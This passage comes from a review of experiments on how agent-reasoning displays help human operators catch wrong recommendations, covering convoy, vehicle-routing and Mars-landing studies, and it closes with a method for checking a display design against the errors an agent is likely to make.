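or about 84 per cent. An operator who doesn't know about the shared feed will feel 97 per cent sure of plans that are wrong about one time in six, despite having checked them properly.

### Errors sorted by what exposes them

Experimenters have made their agents wrong in several ways, and the operator has to look for something different in each case.

| What goes wrong | What exposes it | Where experimenters used it |
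|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a fact that the operator has | The agent's stated reason, compared with that fact | Mercado and colleagues' multi-vehicle missions, Chan's ship identification, the RoboLeader convoys |
| The agent omits a hazard | A symbol on the map that is missing from the graph | The Western Australian vehicle task |
| The agent miscalculates a hazard | Two different numbers for the same hazard | The Western Australian vehicle task |
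| The agent's input data are wrong | Only a source that doesn't share the data | Short's first snowfall experiment comes closest |

When the agent lacks a fact, its reasons can all be true and still let the operator see what is missing, as they did for Mercado and colleagues' participants. But the operator has to know the missing fact from the messages, so the display's usefulness depends on how well the operator remembers them.

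Omitted and miscalculated hazards are both visible on the Western Australian screen, but operators can easily find a miscalculation and miss an omission. An operator who starts from the graph and looks up each symbol on the map will notice that the graph has "+10" where the map has "+14". If the graph leaves out the storm, the same operator will find that every number on it is correct. Only someone who starts from the map and checks whether each hazard on the route appears on the graph will find the omission. A designer could make this easier by listing the hazards that the agent ignored, with its reason for each. The storm would then appear under a heading such as "not on the route", and the operator could see on the map that this was false.

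A display does not reveal errors in its input data. Suppose that in the storm mission the weather feed reports that the storm will add 4 minutes, when it will really add 14. The map and the graph both show 4, and vehicle 1's total comes to 34 minutes, under vehicle 2's 42. The figures on the screen are consistent with one another, but vehicle 1's true total is 44 minutes, so the plan is wrong. However detailed the display is, it does not meet Fok and Weld's condition that an explanation must let the person verify the answer. To catch the error, someone would need a report from outside the system, perhaps from a crew already flying through the storm.

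The vehicle experiments can't show how operators handle this kind of error, because the map in that task is always right. Real sensors and databases do fail, so the laboratory results probably overstate how many mistakes an operator could find by reading the display carefully.

### The convoy experiments

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants always had access to the fact the agent was missing. For each experiment, the researchers recruited 60 participants through a university in Florida and divided them into three groups of 20. Each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles (their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle) as it followed a planned route through a simulated town. When the convoy came near a possible danger, such as a roadside bomb or dense fog, the RoboLeader agent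 suggested a detour, and the participant could accept it or keep to the original route. Over three half-hour missions, each participant received 18 suggestions, 6 of which were wrong.

Icons on the map marked possible dangers, and text messages from a commander told participants whether a danger was real or had cleared. These messages were mixed with others meant for different units. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions. The simulation paused while they decided on a suggested detour, so they had time to think, but they had to connect the suggestion with the right message.

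One of the three groups saw only RoboLeader's suggestion. Another also saw a short reason, such as a potential bomb on the route. The third saw the suggestion, the reason, and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report.

In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route but gave them no other information about it. In the second, a new set of participants saw icons for both routes, and RoboLeader gave longer reasons that covered every icon and the weight the agent gave each one.

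The percentages below, d′ and c all come from published group averages, so d′ and c are approximate. An operator who made no mistakes would have rejected 33 per cent of all suggestions.

| | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right suggestions rejected | All suggestions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One route shown** | | | | | |
| No reason | 46% | 7% | 20% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Reason | 81% | 9% | 33% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
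| Reason and time of report | 56% | 6% | 23% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| **Both routes shown** | | | | | |
| No reason | 83% | 31% | 49% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Reason | 85% | 32% | 49% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Reason and time of report | 75% | 26% | 42% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

In the first experiment, showing the short reason raised the share of wrong suggestions that people rejected from 46 to 81 per cent (p = .001). The difference in how often they rejected right suggestions was small and not significant. With so few people, the size of the gain is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 55 percentage points.

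The reason gave participants almost no new information, because the icon on the map already marked the danger. The researchers point out that every group had everything it needed to route the convoy correctly without the agent. The reason probably helped by naming the danger behind the suggestion, which showed participants which of the commander's messages to think about.

Adding the time of the report undid much of this gain. The researchers included it so that participants would weigh the quality of the information, but they think it made the situation ambiguous, so people fell back on the agent's suggestion. A four-hour-old report of a bomb may still be true, and the display gave no guidance on how old was too old. The commander's message settled the question, but the age of the report may have distracted participants from it.

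The group that caught the most errors rated RoboLeader less usable than the other two groups did, and trusted it significantly less than the group that also saw the times. As in the second multi-vehicle experiment, the ratings were a poor guide to how well the display worked.

### More information, and more rejections of everything

Showing both routes changed the results. In the second experiment, showing the reason did not significantly change how many wrong suggestions people accepted. The estimate makes a gain of more than about 13 percentage points unlikely, but participants who saw no reason already rejected 83 per cent of wrong suggestions, which left little room for improvement. Those who saw the time of the report rejected fewer, but the difference was not significant.

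Wright (2016) concludes in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, the dissertation on these experiments, that more information about the surroundings led people to reject more of the agent's recommendations, whatever reasoning they saw. They did reject more, but many of the extra rejections were mistakes. Among people who saw no reasoning, the share of wrong suggestions rejected rose from 46 to 83 per cent when the map covered both routes, while the share of right suggestions rejected rose from 7 to 31 per cent. Their d′ barely changed, meaning they were hardly better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and their c moved from a strong leaning towards agreement to a slight leaning against it.

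For people who saw the short reason, the extra information lowered overall accuracy from 87 to 74 per cent. They caught about as many errors as before but rejected far more correct suggestions. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 67 per cent.

The icons on the detour may explain this. A participant who sees a hazard on the detour has a reason to refuse it, even when it is still the better choice. If signs of trouble appear as often with right advice as with wrong, they lower trust in every suggestion, much as the weather icons seem to have done for Short's students.

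The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each one because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the experiments, and RoboLeader's messages changed along with the map. Some of the extra rejections may have come from the longer messages.

In Wright and colleagues' second experiment, participants who scored low on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation rejected more wrong suggestions than high scorers did, but only when they could see RoboLeader's reasoning. The effects were large, but one comparison involved only five low scorers, so the result needs repeating.

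### Supporting facts without a recommendation

Every participant in the convoy experiments had a suggestion to judge. People given the same facts without a suggestion might examine them more closely, because they would have no ready answer to rely on. Gegoff and colleagues tested this idea in a 2025 experiment on the vehicle task.

Their 142 students each completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without one, with up to a minute for each mission. Separate groups saw no extra information, a medium display or a high display, and the displays were the same kind as in the 2023 experiment. On the missions without a recommendation, the students used the same graphs to choose a vehicle themselves. The system's calculations would have led to the wrong vehicle on 17.5 per cent of missions.

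The researchers predicted that the extra information would help more without a recommendation, but on average it helped more with one. The two figures for no extra information are estimates calculated from the published averages.

| | No extra information | Medium or high information |
|---|---|---|
| With a recommendation | about 85% correct | 91% correct |
| Without a recommendation | about 83% correct | 86% correct |

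The gain was significant with a recommendation but not without one, and the difference between the two gains was not significant (p = .28). The experiment is therefore good evidence against the prediction, but weaker evidence that the extra information helps only alongside a recommendation. A gain of about three points without a recommendation could be real but too small for the experiment to detect.

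One possible explanation is that the graph was less independent than it seemed. It displayed the system's own calculations, including the wrong ones. A student who chose a vehicle by its shorter bars would make the same mistakes as the system, even without seeing a recommendation. Removing the recommendation does not help the operator if the supporting figures contain the same error.

The evidence that people looked more closely without a recommendation is also weak. After each mission, the students who saw the extra information judged whether it was accurate. They were right 94 per cent of the time without a recommendation and 93 per cent with one (p = .04).

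The overall level is more informative. The information was faulty on roughly a third of missions. Even if every misjudgement had been a missed fault, students would still have noticed close to four faults in five. So people usually find an error when the display shows signs of it, they have a minute to look, and they have to report on it every time. Real operators rarely have to report on the agent's figures.

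Students with the high display were no better at this judgement than students with the medium one, although the high display showed exactly which hazard the system had left out or got wrong. They did make correct choices about four seconds faster (15.7 seconds against 19.9) and reported a lower workload. Because they judged the information about as accurately, they probably saved time by checking faster, not by skipping checks. A clearer mark may therefore save effort when operators have plenty of time and help them catch more errors only when time is short, but the experiment had no short deadline to test that.

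### Showing the situation as well as the plan

Operators can also check advice against the conditions the agent is responding to. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this with people recruited online, who played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and had to decide whether to land a probe or abort. An AI mission computer produced a landing trajectory, and everyone saw six charts describing it, with shading for safe, risky and dangerous values. Participants made a provisional decision, learned what the computer advised, then made a final decision.

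Some groups first saw three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, dust storms near the landing site and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Some of these groups only looked at the screens, while others also answered a question about each one.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 90 people each time. In the first run the computer was always right, and final agreement with it averaged around 90 per cent whether or not people had seen the screens. People who had not seen them agreed with the computer less at first and then changed their minds more often, and because it was always right, deferring to it worked as well as understanding it.

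In the second run, the computer was right on 60 per cent of landings and failed in particular weather, but the researchers did not tell participants this. When its advice was wrong, participants who had seen the state of the world were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with it (p < .001). Agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40 per cent, so participants still followed many of the computer's mistakes. Overall agreement did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .08), as one would expect if the screens mainly affected landings where the computer was wrong.

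This supports giving operators an independent view of the situation, with two reservations. Participants who saw the screens also saw the computer's assessment of whether conditions were safe, which was always right even when the computer's later landing advice was wrong. Some of the benefit may have come from that assessment rather than the screens. Each person also saw only four wrong recommendations, so individual scores were coarse.

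The errors here don't fit neatly into the table above, because the computer failed under a recognisable condition. A dust storm on the screen is a sign that the advice may be unreliable that day, but not proof that it is wrong. The operator still has to find the fault in the charts or learn from experience that the advice tends to be wrong during storms. For agents that fail in patterns, as machine-learning systems often do when conditions differ from their training data, showing the condition may be the most practical kind of mark.

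The group then varied how abstractly the screens presented the same information, and reports that performance and trust held up at every level of abstraction. Next, Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared the screens with an explanation, using data from 180 people working with the computer that was right 60 per cent of the time. Participants had the state of the world, a one-sentence explanation of the advice, both or neither. The explanation cited two or three of the charts as the computer's reasons, for example that the heating looked risky. When the advice was wrong, the cited charts were ambiguous or pointed the other way, so anyone who looked at them could see that the reason was weak.

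People with neither kind of help made the right final decision about 70 per cent of the time. Each kind raised this to about 80 per cent, and results did not differ significantly between the screens, the sentence and the combination. This suggests that a short explanation can work as well as a fuller display when the evidence needed to check it is on the same screen.

Srivastava and Feigh nevertheless prefer the screens. They infer that people who had only the sentence relied more on the AI, because those people more often changed their decision to match the computer's. But the screens came before the provisional decision and the sentence came after it, so people who had seen the screens could use them in their provisional decision and had less reason to change it. The measure also combines good changes, towards right advice, with bad ones. The statistical result is also weaker than reported,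 since the published test statistic corresponds to a p value of about .02, not the printed value below .0001.

The data for the group with no help and the group with only the screens came from the earlier experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign all 180 people at the same time. A large distortion is unlikely because the tasks and scenarios were the same, but differences between the samples could explain the small difference in how often people changed their minds.

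### Text and graphics

The maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues is the fairest comparison of text with graphics. In it, a highlighted route exposed more of the AI's mistakes than written directions did. The highlighting was on the maze itself, so the AI's suggested route and the evidence against it were in the same place.

Gegoff and colleagues give a similar explanation for their high display being faster to use than their medium one, even though it contained more information. They credit its simple symbols, which they contrast with the text or complicated graphics used in vehicle experiments. They didn't test this by presenting the same content in both forms.

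In the second convoy experiment, participants who saw the longest messages spotted fewer threats on the camera feeds than those who saw the reason without the times (about 40 against 48, p = .05). Reading the longer messages may have left them less time to watch the feeds.

Text can do things a bar graph can't easily do, such as explain why the agent ignored a hazard or state an assumption, as in the second multi-vehicle experiment. But when the operator has to compare one number with another, a symbol next to the original figure is probably better.

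### Checking a design against its likely errors

A designer can apply all this by listing the errors the agent is likely to make and checking that each one leaves a visible mark. Testers' records and reports from the field are the obvious places to start. The designer can then estimate how often each error will occur and how likely a careful operator is to find it on the display. The largest share of wrong plans that operators could catch by checking is

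Σ (share of errors of each kind × chance of finding that kind)

The figures in this example are invented.

| Error | Share of wrong plans | Chance of finding it now | Chance after changes | Change to the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent lacks a fact the operator has | 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |
| Hazard omitted | 20% | 0.5 | 0.8 | List of ignored hazards, with reasons |
| Hazard miscalculated | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |
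| Wrong input data | 30% | 0 | 0.6 | Reading from a second sensor |

Checking could catch at most 51 per cent of wrong plans with the present display and 75 per cent after the changes. Training, warnings and extra time can bring operators closer to these limits but can't raise them. In this example, most of the gain comes from the second sensor, which doesn't explain any more of the agent's reasoning. If some errors do much more damage than others, the designer should weight them by harm as well as frequency.

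The designer should test these estimates. A simple method is to put each error into the system deliberately, show the screen to someone who knows the right answer, and ask them to point to what reveals the error. If they can't find anything, an operator who doesn't know the answer can't be expected to either. The designer should also show the same person screens on which the advice is right and check whether the same sign appears. If it does, operators will either learn to ignore it or reject good plans because of it, as many of the convoy participants did.

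Some errors can't be made visible on any display because there is no second source to check against. In those cases, the display should identify the figures that the operator can't check, so that people don't mistake agreement on the screen for confirmation. If an error in one of these figures could cause serious harm, the organisation should find another way to confirm the figure before anyone acts on the plan.
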